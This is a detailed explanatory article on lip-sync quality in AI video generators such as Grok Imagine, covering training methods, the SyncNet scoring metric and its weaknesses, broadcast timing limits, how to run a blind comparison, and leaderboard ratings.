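Ma and colleagues' background positions give parts of the image such as wallpaper something harmless to attend to instead of the last sound. Their three changes together raised the lip-sync score by about a third, while the word error rate of the speech barely changed, from 4.52% to 4.63%. The model's speech was already clear when its lip sync was poor, so the two are separate achievements, and xAI's June claim to have improved both combines two claims.

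*Baton* (2026), a model that plans picture and sound before generating either, provides some evidence that the clock matters. Removing the time markers from its planning stage hurt the results more than any other change in that set of tests, because the two plans no longer lined up.

MOVA's result is the most relevant to a company that updates its product often, because an operator can change the guidance setting overnight without new training. Raising guidance from 1.0 to 3.0 increased the sync score from 6.28 to 7.77, while a measure of wrong words and wrong speakers rose only from 0.177 to 0.188. Raising it further to 4.0 added little sync and increased that error to 0.264. The speech also sounded slightly less natural as guidance increased.

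Viewers didn't prefer the version with better lip sync. In MOVA's human comparisons, the 720p version with guidance at 3.5 had an Elo rating of 1014.5, against 1025.3 for the version without the boost. That small gap means viewers would choose the less synchronized version about 52% of the time. The team's explanation is that strong guidance between streams makes the model follow the prompt less closely. A developer who tunes a model to win general preference votes could end up with worse lip sync than the model can deliver.

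*Apollo* (2026) challenges the two-network design. It compares a single network for both streams with two linked ones, and the single network scored 6.79 for sync while the pair scored 3.76. But the two-network version got about two thirds of its words wrong, far more than Ovi, LTX-2 or MOVA did in Ma and colleagues' tests. The difference in sync scores may therefore reflect a weak two-network version more than a flaw in the design.

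In tests by Ma and colleagues, the type of shot affected lip-sync scores more than the choice of model. They tested four models with the same spoken lines on portraits of people keeping still and on full-body shots of people moving. Every model scored between 2.2 and 2.5 points lower on the full-body shots, while the best and worst models on either set were only about 0.8 points apart. Part of the drop may come from SyncNet, which also has less detail to work with when the face is small, but a close-up demonstration clearly has an advantage.

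### What could improve lip sync between versions

Better training data is an obvious candidate for improving lip sync. Ordinary video includes many dubbed films, voice-overs and speakers with their backs to the camera, which train a model to produce speech without matching lip movements. Low and colleagues found that even a small amount of out-of-sync material could harm lip sync, though they don't say by how much. They used SyncNet to measure the offset between audio and video in their speech clips, and kept only clips with an offset of three frames or less and a minimum level of confidence.

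MOVA's developers filtered more heavily. Just over a quarter of their raw footage, by duration, passed the checks on sound, picture and alignment. For the second stage of training, they also selected about 2.5 million clips with good SyncNet scores. The sync score rose noticeably in that stage, but they had changed the noise settings and the role of the text at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the filter alone. They also used SyncNet for the final scores, and a model trained on clips selected by SyncNet may do better on its test than with human viewers.

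More training data doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Ma and colleagues report training on about 4 million clips, compared with 30.7 million for Ovi and 50 million for MOVA. Their model still matched Ovi on portraits and slightly beat both on moving figures. It started from a strong 14-billion-parameter video model, so it's less surprising that it needed fewer clips.

More training can improve lip sync, depending on the kind. The SII-OpenMOSS team saw sync improve over a long run of joint training and level off near the end. It concluded that a model needs many examples, as well as links between the streams, to learn which mouth shape goes with which phoneme. Short extra rounds of the same kind of training have helped less. When Cheng and colleagues trained Ovi further on 5,000 well-synchronized clips, its sync score fell from 7.08 to 6.75. They suspect that the model picked up incidental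 features such as camera motion and head position. In *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (2026), ordinary additional training barely improved the sync of LTX-2 and another joint model, JavisDiT++, but training that directly corrected how the streams attend to each other did improve it.

Preference tuning addresses the weakness in the loss. The developers show the model pairs of clips, one good and one bad, and adjust it to favour the good one. Usually people or an automatic judge choose between generated clips, which is slow and expensive. Cheng and colleagues instead made clear examples of bad timing from synchronized clips, by changing the speed of the sound or picture or by replacing one of them with that of another clip. They began with an even mix of speed changes and swaps, then gradually replaced the swaps, which are easy to detect, with the subtler speed changes.

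The gain for speech was modest. Ovi's score rose from 7.08 to 7.18, and a second SyncNet measure, in which lower is better, fell from 8.15 to 7.83. Another table in the paper gives a first score of 7.26 for what appears to be the same tuned set-up, a difference nearly as large as the gain itself. Ten judges also preferred the tuned model's timing to that of the model given ordinary extra training, on 40 clips chosen because the original Ovi had visibly failed on them.

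Cheng and colleagues also spoiled clips by shifting the whole soundtrack by up to 2.5 seconds, but training against those clips made lip sync worse, at 6.57. This fits their view that a constant delay isn't the usual fault in generated speech. If they are right, shifting the soundtrack in an editor will fix fewer clips than users might hope.

ByteDance also tuned Seedance 1.5 pro with human feedback. ByteDance Seed says this improved motion, looks and sound quality, but doesn't list lip sync among the gains.

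The most direct way to keep a short lip closure from disappearing inside a long video position is to make each position cover less time. If each position held two frames instead of four, it would last 83 ms. This would roughly double the number of video positions and roughly quadruple the work of attention, which compares every position with every other. MOVA already handles about 160,000 video positions, across both the picture and time, for an eight-second 720p clip. None of the reports on Ovi, LTX-2 and MOVA tests shorter positions, so their benefit for lip sync is a reasonable guess.

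To produce 1080p video, LTX-2 first generates the clip at about half a megapixel, which is less than 720p. This step determines the basic lip sync, and the model adds detail afterward. xAI's 1080p mode may work in a similar way.

Of these possible improvements, xAI and Musk have publicly mentioned only more training, which Musk promised for a future model in his April post about Imagine 2.0. xAI didn't say in June what had improved the speech in Video 1.5. In January it wrote that it had refined its models through "multiple rounds of close partner feedback", but it was discussing speed and cost, and feedback from business customers isn't the same as preference tuning. It hasn't said whether it filters training clips for sync, how it uses guidance, or how finely its model divides time.

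## How to test lip sync

xAI's announcements contain no measurements of lip sync, so anyone who wants to know whether a new version of Grok Imagine beats the old one has to make clips with both and compare them. That takes a fixed set of spoken lines and starting pictures, a check of the timing, and a vote by people who don't know which version made which clip. Software can score the clips as well, but the vote should decide, because the usual automatic score sometimes ranks generated clips above film of real people talking.

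The comparison needs clips from both versions. Developers can request a model by name as long as xAI keeps it running. App users mostly get the current model, so they have to save clips before an update. A full test of Musk's April claim may be impossible because it is unclear which model he was describing.

### How early or late the sound can be

The usual standard for timing is *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (Recommendation BT.1359), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets broadcasting standards. The ITU lists the 1998 version as in force. It draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, viewers began to notice an error when the sound was about 45 ms early or 125 ms late, and stopped accepting it at about 90 ms early or 185 ms late.

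In the recommendation, a positive number means early sound, so the limits of acceptability are +90 and −185 ms. Other software may use the opposite sign. Delaying the soundtrack of a well-synchronized clip by a known amount shows which sign the program uses for late sound.

The limits are looser for late sound than for early sound, probably because in person we hear a voice slightly after we see the lips move, never before. Light arrives almost at once, while the voice of someone 15 metres away takes about 44 ms to reach us.

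At 24 frames per second, a two-frame error is 83 ms. Most viewers won't notice it if the sound is late, but if the sound is early, the error is well past the point where viewers notice and only 7 ms inside the limit of what they accept.

| Error at 24 frames per second | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (42 ms) | Just under the point of notice | Not noticeable |
| 2 frames (83 ms) | Noticeable, barely acceptable | Not noticeable |
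| 3 frames (125 ms) | Unacceptable | At the point of notice |
| 4 frames (167 ms) | Unacceptable | Noticeable, acceptable |
| 5 frames (208 ms) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A reviewer who writes that a clip is "two frames out" without giving the direction has therefore left out the part that matters most.

These limits are only a guide for generated video. They come from television footage of real speakers, whose mouths made the right shapes, and they apply to a constant delay. In a generated clip, the delay can change from one word to the next.

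You can measure the offset by hand in a video editor. Choose a word that begins with *p* and measure the gap between the first frame in which the lips part and the burst of sound in the waveform. It helps to do this near the beginning, middle and end of the clip, because if the gap is the same each time, shifting the soundtrack by that amount will fix it. This method is accurate only to about a frame, which is nearly the whole tolerance for sound that arrives before the picture.

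### How SyncNet scores a clip

Most of the sync scores in the previous section are based on SyncNet, a network Chung and Zisserman introduced in 2016 in *Out of time*. They built it to find timing errors in television broadcasts, and others later used it to grade generated faces.

The network has two halves. One takes five consecutive grey images of the mouth, which last 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second. The other takes 0.2 seconds of sound, represented by its energy in 13 pitch bands. Each half turns its input into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. Chung and Zisserman trained them on about 600 hours of BBC news so that the embeddings of a mouth and its own sound would be close together. They also paired mouth images with sound from up to two seconds away in the same clip, and pushed those embeddings apart. Because both sounds came from the same person, the network couldn't succeed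 by recognizing the speaker and had to learn the timing.

To score a new clip, the program slides the sound against the picture, one frame at a time, up to a second in each direction. At each shift $k$ it computes the average distance between the mouth and sound embeddings:

$$D(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_i-a_{i+k}\rVert$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of the mouth at moment $i$, $a_{i+k}$ is the embedding of the sound $k$ frames later, and $N$ is the number of moments. Three results come from this curve:

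- The sync offset is the shift at which $D(k)$ is smallest.
- The distance, LSE-D, is the value of $D(k)$ at that shift. Lower is better.
- The confidence, LSE-C, is the median of $D(k)$ over all the shifts minus that smallest value. Higher is better.

If the distances have a median of 13.5 and drop to a minimum of 7.0 when the program moves the sound two frames earlier, the sound was two frames late, or 80 ms at 25 frames per second. LSE-D is 7.0, and LSE-C is 6.5. If the sound had nothing to do with the mouth, the distance would be nearly the same at every shift and LSE-C would be close to zero.

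Averaging the measured offset between sound and video over a clip is much more reliable than using a single sample. Chung and Zisserman found that the offset from one 0.2-second sample was accurate enough that a viewer wouldn't notice the error in 81% of cases, compared with more than 99% when they averaged over a clip. Some samples contain no speech, so they can't be used to measure the timing.

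*A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) introduced the names LSE-D and LSE-C, where LSE stands for "lip sync error". The paper also introduced Wav2Lip, a program that redraws the mouth in existing video to fit new speech. The researchers wanted a measure of the lips alone, because the common measures of picture quality covered the whole face. Many later papers call the same two numbers Sync-D and Sync-C, or "SyncNet confidence".

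The program computes both scores at the best shift, which in effect corrects any constant delay first. A clip whose sound is always 300 ms late can therefore get the same LSE-D and LSE-C as a perfectly timed one, although viewers would find it hard to watch. A test that reports the confidence without the offset doesn't measure timing.

### What benchmarks for joint generation use

Most researchers who test models that generate video and sound together still rely on SyncNet for speech, ten years after it came out. *MOVA* reports the SyncNet scores LSE-C and LSE-D, and so do Cheng and colleagues. For sounds such as drumming, Cheng and colleagues use DeSync, a score from the newer network Synchformer, which estimates the time gap between any visible event and its sound.

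*AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines SyncNet's confidence with its offset. It divides its 470 prompts into a normal set, with one or two speakers against a clean background, and a hard set, with three or four speakers, overlapping speech or partly hidden faces. Kling 2.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, led the normal set with 8.10, ahead of Google's Veo 3 Fast at 6.59 and OpenAI's Sora 2 at 4.91. Every model scored lower on the hard set, where Kling dropped to 3.98 and Sora 2, at 3.79, overtook Veo, at 3.45.

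The score also had a correlation of 0.82 with the choices of four experts, but this was calculated from only four data points, one for each model. With so few points, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 18% of the time.

*AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measures lip sync with the SyncNet offset alone. Average errors ranged from 2.0 frames for LTX-2.3, a successor to LTX-2, to 5.4 for Ovi, with Kling 2.6 at 2.3 and Sora 2 at 4.5. These averages can't be compared with the broadcast limits because they don't show whether the sound was early or late, and a two-frame error could be harmless or annoying depending on which it was. Only 44% of the 235 prompts involve speech. Ten experts checked six of the benchmark's other measures against their own judgement, but not the SyncNet offset.

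*VABench* (2025) measures synchronization with DeSync and reports good agreement with six professional evaluators, who rated clips from three systems. DeSync is a good choice for measuring timing. In *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) took 75 well-synchronized real clips, shifted the sound by known amounts and checked whether four automatic scores worsened as the shift grew. On a scale where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no response, DeSync scored 0.84 and the next best metric scored 0.39.

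Sharma and Tapadiya measured agreement among the four scores as if each score were a rater, and found almost none (0.066, against about 0.71 for human raters in earlier work). They also found that a gap between two models could be noise if it was smaller than 13% to 17% of a score's range. Their clips show many kinds of events and they did not audit SyncNet, so the results don't carry over directly to speech, but they do suggest some caution about any ranking that depends on the second decimal place.

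### Where the automatic scores fail

The paper that introduced LSE-D and LSE-C contains evidence against them. Prajwal and colleagues collected real videos from YouTube and asked 14 people to rate sync accuracy out of 5. The untouched footage got 4.83, while the basic Wav2Lip model got between 3.98 and 4.24, depending on the kind of video. But SyncNet's confidence was higher for Wav2Lip (7.27 to 8.22) than for the real footage (7.05).

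Newer models also score higher than real recordings. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper describing a model for making talking avatars, reports a confidence of 8.97 for its own clips and 7.93 for real recordings. Seedance 2.0 (8.86) and Veo 3.1 (8.05) also scored above the real recordings. No speaker can be better synchronized with their own voice than they are, so these higher scores must reflect something else, although *Avatar V* presents its own result as superior alignment. By distance, which comes from the same network as confidence, Seedance and Veo were worse than the real recordings.

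*Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) warns that models can raise SyncNet's confidence score by exaggerating lip motion. Real people mumble and barely move their lips, which gives SyncNet less to match, so real footage can score lower than generated video.

A model's score can also rise because its developers trained it with SyncNet, the network used to compute LSE-C. *SyncEdit* (2026) reports the highest LSE-C in its comparison for LatentSync, which was trained this way. Prajwal and colleagues also trained Wav2Lip with a modified SyncNet, although they evaluated it with the original. If xAI began training Grok Imagine with SyncNet between two versions, the score could jump without viewers seeing much difference.

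The bias also affects audio. *LipDiffuser* (2025) compares systems that generate speech from silent lip movements with systems that clean up a noisy recording of the real voice. The generated speech generally scored better on SyncNet, probably, according to the paper, because of SyncNet's own biases rather than anything a listener would perceive.

LSE-C can rank models poorly. In *PVSync*, Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had 180 blinded raters score 324 clips from 13 talking-head models. They first removed any constant offset between sound and picture, so that the raters judged only whether the mouth matched the speech. LSE-C's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking. The researchers' own score, which checks each speech sound separately and can catch lips that never close on a *p*, reached 0.83. They have an interest in their score doing well, and 13 models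 is a small sample, but the gap is large.

Earlier work supports this. *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between LSE-D and human ratings. Most clips with poor LSE-D scores, between 7 and 10, still got more than 4 out of 5 from viewers. In *A Comparative Study of Perceptual Quality Metrics for Audio-driven Talking Head Videos* (2024), only the offset, out of SyncNet's three outputs, predicted human choices even moderately well.

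SyncNet does detect real sync errors. In *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) introduced small timing errors around single sounds in videos of Angela Merkel and collected nearly 7,000 usable human ratings. Both the ratings and SyncNet's scores got worse as the errors grew, but small edits to the sound hurt SyncNet's scores far more than the ratings. SyncNet also responded most to pauses and to sounds such as *p*, *b* and *m*, where a careful viewer would look too. A large drop in the score therefore probably indicates a real problem, but a small rise isn't evidence of better lip sync.

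Some kinds of clip deserve extra suspicion:

Side views may be less of a problem than people assume. Nayak and colleagues found that the angle of the head made little difference in talks and podcasts where the speaker mostly faces the camera. Their result doesn't settle the case of a full profile, which hides half the mouth. Real footage from the television series *Heroes* had an average confidence of only 3.6, compared with about 7 to 8 for most English collections. They attributed this to the variety of poses, lighting and perspectives, and possibly to compression. A moody cinematic clip could therefore score badly even if its lip sync is perfect.

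For cartoon characters, such as a talking dragon, human judgement is a better test of lip sync than SyncNet. SyncNet was trained on news programmes, and the software first has to find a human face. *SyncEdit* therefore reports the share of clips of stylized characters that human evaluators confirmed as correct. *LiveSync* reports SyncNet scores on a sample that includes stylized and non-human faces, but that doesn't show that the scores are right.

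**Singing.** None of these studies measured how well SyncNet handles songs. Its scores may be unreliable there, because neither the mouth nor the sound changes much during a long held note. Shifting the audio by a few frames then barely affects how well the two match, so the confidence score falls even if the sync is perfect.

**Several speakers.** Chung and Zisserman excluded clips with more than one face from SyncNet's training data. SyncNet can still help identify the speaker if the tester scores each face separately and picks the one with the highest confidence. In their test on a panel discussion, this was right almost every time with four seconds of video, but it was noticeably less accurate with under half a second, so it could miss a quick "yes" from the wrong mouth. The low scores on the hard set of *AVBench* may reflect bad lip sync, problems with the scoring, or both.

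**Other languages.** Chung and Zisserman tried Korean and Japanese videos and were pleased with the results, but gave no figures. Nayak and colleagues found a confidence of 6.29 for real German speech, lower than for all the English collections except *Heroes*. Most of the German speech came from one speaker, so the language may not be the reason for the lower score. Either way, a lower score in German would not show that Grok Imagine is worse at German. It is better to compare old and new versions within each language.

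Length matters too, since Nayak and colleagues saw scores vary more in short clips. A single six-second clip says little.

### Setting up a blind comparison

The tester writes the lines and chooses the starting pictures before making any clips. Twenty lines and ten faces give 200 combinations, and the tester makes one clip of each combination with each version. Using image-to-video for both versions keeps the face and framing the same. Most lines should have plenty of *p*, *b*, *m*, *f* and *v*, which have clear lip positions. Stephen and colleagues' model identified these sounds from the mouth alone at least 97% of the time, but identified the group with *k* and *g*, which have no lip shape of their own, only 33% of the time. The test should also include a few lines with a pause in the middle and some scenes with two people.

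Testers should keep every clip, because choosing the best takes would hide how often each version fails. If either version refuses a prompt or returns an error, they should drop that pair and report how often this happened, because users would care about that too.

The next step is to remove anything that reveals which version made a clip. This means converting all clips to the same resolution, length, loudness and file format, cropping out any watermark, and giving the files random names. The order within each pair should also be random. Ideally, the person who runs the session doesn't know which version made each clip either.

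The ITU's conditions for viewing tests are still sensible: at least 15 viewers, lips that are easy to see, and sessions under half an hour. Two hundred pairs of six-second clips take 40 minutes to play, not counting time to answer, so each viewer should judge only some of them. Viewers should avoid Bluetooth headphones, which can add a delay.

One careful viewer is not enough to judge lip sync. Stephen and colleagues showed people half-second pieces of generated video, with a little context on either side, and asked whether the mouth matched the speech. A single rater flagged 59% of the pieces that most of the other raters judged bad, and 16% of the pieces that most of them judged good.

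Ask about each kind of fault separately:

1. In which clip do the lips move at the right time?
2. In which clip do the mouth shapes fit the words better?
3. In each clip, does the right person speak, and does everyone else keep their mouth still?
4. Which voice is clearer and more natural? (Play the sound without the picture.)

A single question about which clip is better would mix lip sync up with lighting, movement and everything else. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* used seven separate criteria in its human tests, and the smaller of its two models beat a rival on speech synchronization and on teeth and mouth but lost to it on visual quality. *MOVA* also asked about lip sync separately from general synchrony, picture quality, sound and how well the clip followed the prompt.

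Viewers may find it hard to judge timing and mouth shape separately. Stephen and colleagues used a solution that is easy to copy. They asked about timing first, then shifted each soundtrack to the position that best matched the video and showed the clips again to ask about mouth shape.

*MTAVG-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a useful list of faults to check for in the scenes with two people, including lips that move without speech, speech without moving lips, and lines given to the wrong character. Lip-sync errors were the most common fault in its collection of conversations from Veo 3.1, Wan 2.5 and Sora 2. The collection excludes clips without visible errors, though, so it doesn't show how often the models fail.

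Pauses are also worth checking. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) includes a measure of how still the lips stay during silence, which neither of SyncNet's scores measures separately.

Finally, it helps to include some real footage. A few pairs of the same real clip, with the sound delayed by 300 ms in one copy, will show which viewers are paying attention. Pairs of real and generated speech will show whether the new version's lip sync is any good.

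### How many pairs are enough

Suppose viewers prefer the new version in 60 of 100 pairs. With $\hat p = 0.6$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval (in the form known as the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=0.596\pm0.094$$

or about 50% to 69%. The result is compatible with a clear improvement and with almost none. An exact calculation is slightly less kind: if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up 5.7% of the time. So 60 out of 100 is a hint, and the tester needs more pairs.

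How many more depends on the size of the real difference. If a share $p$ of all possible pairs would go to the new version, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{0.98+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p=0.6$ this gives (1.39 ÷ 0.1)², or about 194.

| True preference for the new version | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
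| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The last row matches the gap between the two MOVA settings described earlier, which is too small for a hobbyist to confirm. But Musk said the lip sync was *much* better, and if that is true, 50 to 100 pairs should be enough to show it.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If ten people vote on the same ten pairs, their 100 votes are not independent, because one botched clip will lose all ten of its votes. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair, the 100 votes give only about as much information as 27 independent ones (100 ÷ 3.7), and the interval around 60% widens to about 41% to 76%. Making more clips therefore helps more than finding more people to vote on the same clips. Even 200 combinations of 20 lines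 and ten faces are not fully independent, because they reuse lines and faces, so the numbers in the table are minimums.

Allow viewers to call a tie. Yang and colleagues count a tie as half a win:

$$\text{win ratio}=\frac{W+0.5\,T}{W+T+L}$$

where $W$, $T$ and $L$ are wins, ties and losses. With 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, the ratio is 60%. Report the ties as well, because many ties mean that most users won't notice the upgrade.

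It helps to choose the deciding question in advance, because with four questions and no real difference, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. For a claim about lip sync, the natural choice is mouth shape, with timing second. The claim holds up if the whole confidence interval is above 50% and fails if it is all below. An interval that includes 50% refutes the claim only if it is narrow. With about 385 pairs, the interval extends five points on either side. If it then runs from 46% to 56%, for example, any improvement is too small to justify the word "much".

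### A checklist for someone who has only the app

1. Write down the date, the app version, the mode and the resolution. Note the model's name if the app shows it.
2. Choose one picture of a face that looks at the camera with a closed mouth and fills at least a third of the frame's height. Add a picture of two people.
3. Use the same lines every time. "Bob may buy me a puppy" is a good one. Add a line with a pause and a line for one of the two people.
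4. Make ten clips of the puppy line and a few of the others. Keep them all, including the bad ones.
5. Play the sound through the phone's speaker or wired headphones.
6. Listen once with your eyes closed to judge the voice on its own.
7. Watch at full speed. Does the sound come before the lips move, or after? Early sound is the worse fault.
8. Go through the clip slowly and count how often the lips really touch. In the puppy line it should be six times.
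9. Check that the lips stay still in the pause, and that only the right person's mouth moves.
10. Count the clips you would be happy to show someone. Seven out of ten sounds precise, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.
11. After an update, repeat all of this with the same pictures and lines. Then ask a friend to shuffle the old and new clips and show them to people who don't know which are which.

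## What rankings and reviewers found

Outside viewers have compared Grok Imagine's clips with those of rival models tens of thousands of times, but they nearly always judged the whole clip. The most relevant result for speech comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and ranks video generators separately with and without sound. In August 2026, versions 1.0 and 1.5 were level in its silent image-to-video ranking, but 1.5 was clearly ahead in the ranking with sound. This fits xAI's claim that speech had improved, though better sound effects or music could also explain the lead. Grok Imagine also trailed the best models by more in the ranking with sound.

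### How votes become a rating

The other main ranking comes from Arena, formerly LMArena, a site where the public compares AI models. On both sites, a viewer watches two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. An Elo rating condenses many such choices into one number per model. The gap between two ratings predicts how often viewers will prefer model A to model B:

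$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a prediction of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

In chess, where the system comes from, ratings traditionally change after each game. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different procedure, which fits all the votes at once with what statisticians call a Bradley-Terry model. It looks for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable:

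$$\hat R=\arg\max_R\sum_{\text{votes}}\log\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{loser}}-R_{\text{winner}})/400}}$$

If viewers prefer A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100, each gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. A is then 141 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts A would win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This makes it practical to rank fifty models, but it assumes one number can describe each of them. A model that is excellent at landscapes and poor at speech gets a rating somewhere in between.

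The formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 300 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, so whoever runs the ranking has to fix the scale, for example by giving one model a set score. Artificial Analysis changed that model during 2026. In August, Seedance 1.5 pro had exactly 1,000 points in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. By October, Kling 3.0 had that score in the company's *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 went from 1,111 to 1,067 even though its lead grew from 39 points to 67 over Kling 3.0 and from 27 to 39 over Google's Veo 3.1.

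### The launch scores

In early June BASENOR reported that Video 1.5 Preview had entered Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking in first place, with a rating of 1404 ± 6, 52 points above version 1.0. By the formula, a lead of 52 points means that viewers prefer the new version about 57% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-52/400}}=0.574$$

That is a real but modest advantage. Someone running the home test described earlier would need to compare about 350 pairs of clips to have a good chance of detecting it.

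The 1404 is probably a mistake. BASENOR seems to have given version 1.5 its predecessor's score from a different site, Arena. On March 6, three months before the preview, Arena (2026) had an xAI model in first place for image-to-video at 1404 ± 6. The page identifies models only by company, but it lists two from xAI, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the site had added version 1.0 in two resolutions by early February. The figure also doesn't fit Artificial Analysis's scale. In August, the leader of its silent image-to-video ranking had 1,365 points, and the leader with sound had 1,191.

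The 52-point gap may still have a real basis. Adding 52 to 1,404 gives 1,456, which is close to the 1,453 that Arena showed for version 1.5 on December 1. Version 1.0 had 1,410 that day, so the gap was 43 points, which predicts that voters would prefer version 1.5 56% of the time.

A second reported score, 1,473 on Arena and ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, is unconfirmed, and Arena's changelog has no entry for the day version 1.5 joined the image-to-video list. The score is plausible for June, because *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives Seedance 2.0 an early Arena rating of 1,454 for image-to-video. Arena had labelled that rating preliminary, as it does for models that voters first saw anonymously, before their public release. By December, Seedance 2.0 was 26 points ahead.

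Nobody should set 1473 beside 1404 and conclude that version 1.5 did 69 points better on one site than on the other. The two scales have different starting points, and the sites use different voters, prompts and sets of rivals. The same three models got these image-to-video ratings in 2026:

| Ranking | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, August, silent | 1,325 | 1,328 | 1,337 |
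| Artificial Analysis, August, with sound | 1,076 | 1,111 | 1,191 |
| Artificial Analysis, October, with sound | Not listed | 1,067 | 1,121 |
| Arena, December 1, sound varies | 1,410 | 1,453 | 1,479 |

Version 1.5's ratings differ by as much as 386 points from row to row, yet the order of the models never changes.

### Whether voters heard the sound

Artificial Analysis ranks silent clips separately from clips with sound and never pairs one kind with the other. Votes between silent clips are not evidence about speech. In the current version of the rankings with sound, the company asks voters to use headphones and to judge the sound as well as the picture. They can't vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. The company also adjusts every clip to about the same loudness, so that no model wins by being louder.

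Arena pairs models at random, and some produce no audio, so what voters hear varies from one pair to the next, according to its help page. Voters have to view both clips, but the page lists no requirement to listen. Arena says that since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt votes on a pair, so the voter at least knows what the character was supposed to say.

Sound seems to affect Arena's results. On December 1 Arena listed Google's older Veo 3 twice, in 23rd place with audio and in 33rd without. But the site's three video rankings are for text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, with no separate ranking for clips with sound. A high Arena rating therefore may or may not reflect good speech.

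Neither site's overall rating isolates lip sync, but Artificial Analysis now includes "Dialogue & Lip Sync" among the ten capabilities its prompts test. These prompts cover one or several speakers, and both voice-over and on-screen speech. Voters see a short hint about what to look for. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for a capability once it has enough votes, and a lip sync score for version 1.5 would be the closest thing to an independent assessment. The October ranking can't be used instead, because Artificial Analysis had not yet added these categories to image-to-video with sound.

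The overall rating is a poor measure of lip sync, because speech is only a small part of it. Suppose a new version wins 75% of the comparisons about dialogue and exactly half of all the others. If one comparison in ten is about dialogue, the new version wins 52.5% overall, which is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(52.5/47.5), or 17 points. The margin of error on version 1.5's rating in October was ±17 points. So a large improvement in lip sync could fall within the margin of error, and a lead of 40 or 50 points could arise without any improvement in lip sync. Viewers may even prefer the version with worse lip sync, as they did in MOVA's human comparisons.

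### What changes when the sound is on

Comparing the two August rankings avoids part of this problem, because better lip sync can raise a model's rating only in the ranking with sound. In the silent ranking, version 1.5 was 3 points ahead of version 1.0, which means viewers preferred it about half the time. With sound, it was 35 points ahead, which means they preferred it 55% of the time. Artificial Analysis gives margins of error of ±8 and ±6 for the two ratings with sound, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

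So most of what viewers liked better about version 1.5 was probably the soundtrack or how well it fitted the picture. In June, xAI had also promised better motion and physics, but version 1.5 barely gained in the silent ranking. However, the two rankings come from separate votes, and different prompts could account for some of the change. The comparison also doesn't show whether viewers were responding to better lip sync, a clearer voice or more convincing sound effects.

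The same subtraction shows version 1.5 doing less well against rivals. The next table gives the predicted share of viewers who would choose each rival over version 1.5, based on the August ratings.

| Rival | Silent | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 51% | 61% |
| MiniMax H3 (MiniMax) | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | 55% | 60% |

Version 1.5 was nearly level with Seedance 2.0 when the sound was off, but 80 points behind when it was on. Against these three models, then, Grok Imagine's weakness was mainly in its audio, or in how well the audio matched the video.

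Version 1.0 had shown a similar weakness in text-to-video. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked it 11th, although it was 4th in the silent ranking. The ranks exaggerate the drop, since the margins of error allowed any place from 8th to 13th with sound, so the gaps in score are a better guide. Kling 3.0 Omni was one point behind version 1.0 without sound and 21 points ahead with it. Veo 3.1 was not among the top five silent models but was 16 points ahead of version 1.0 with sound.

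### The latest standing

On December 1, 2026, version 1.5 was 11th of 51 models in Arena's image-to-video ranking. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,510 points, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1,498. MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 had 1,495 each. The formula predicts that viewers would choose the leader over version 1.5 in 58% of pairs, and Seedance 2.5 over it in 56%. No Veo model was in the top fifteen. Arena ranks the 720p version of 1.5, so its position doesn't reflect the 1080p mode that xAI added in July.

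Version 1.0 was 15th on the same list, which it had led in February and March. Its lead was always small, and on February 10 Arena rated it 1402 ± 9 and a Google model 1401 ± 12. Between March and December its rating rose slightly, from 1404 to 1410, while newer models overtook it.

For speech, the October ranking with sound is more relevant, even though it is older. Artificial Analysis had version 1.5 in 9th place of 23, with a rating of 1067 ± 17:

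- Viewers would prefer Seedance 2.5, at 1,138, about 60% of the time.
- They would prefer the older Seedance 2.0, at 1,121, about 58% of the time.
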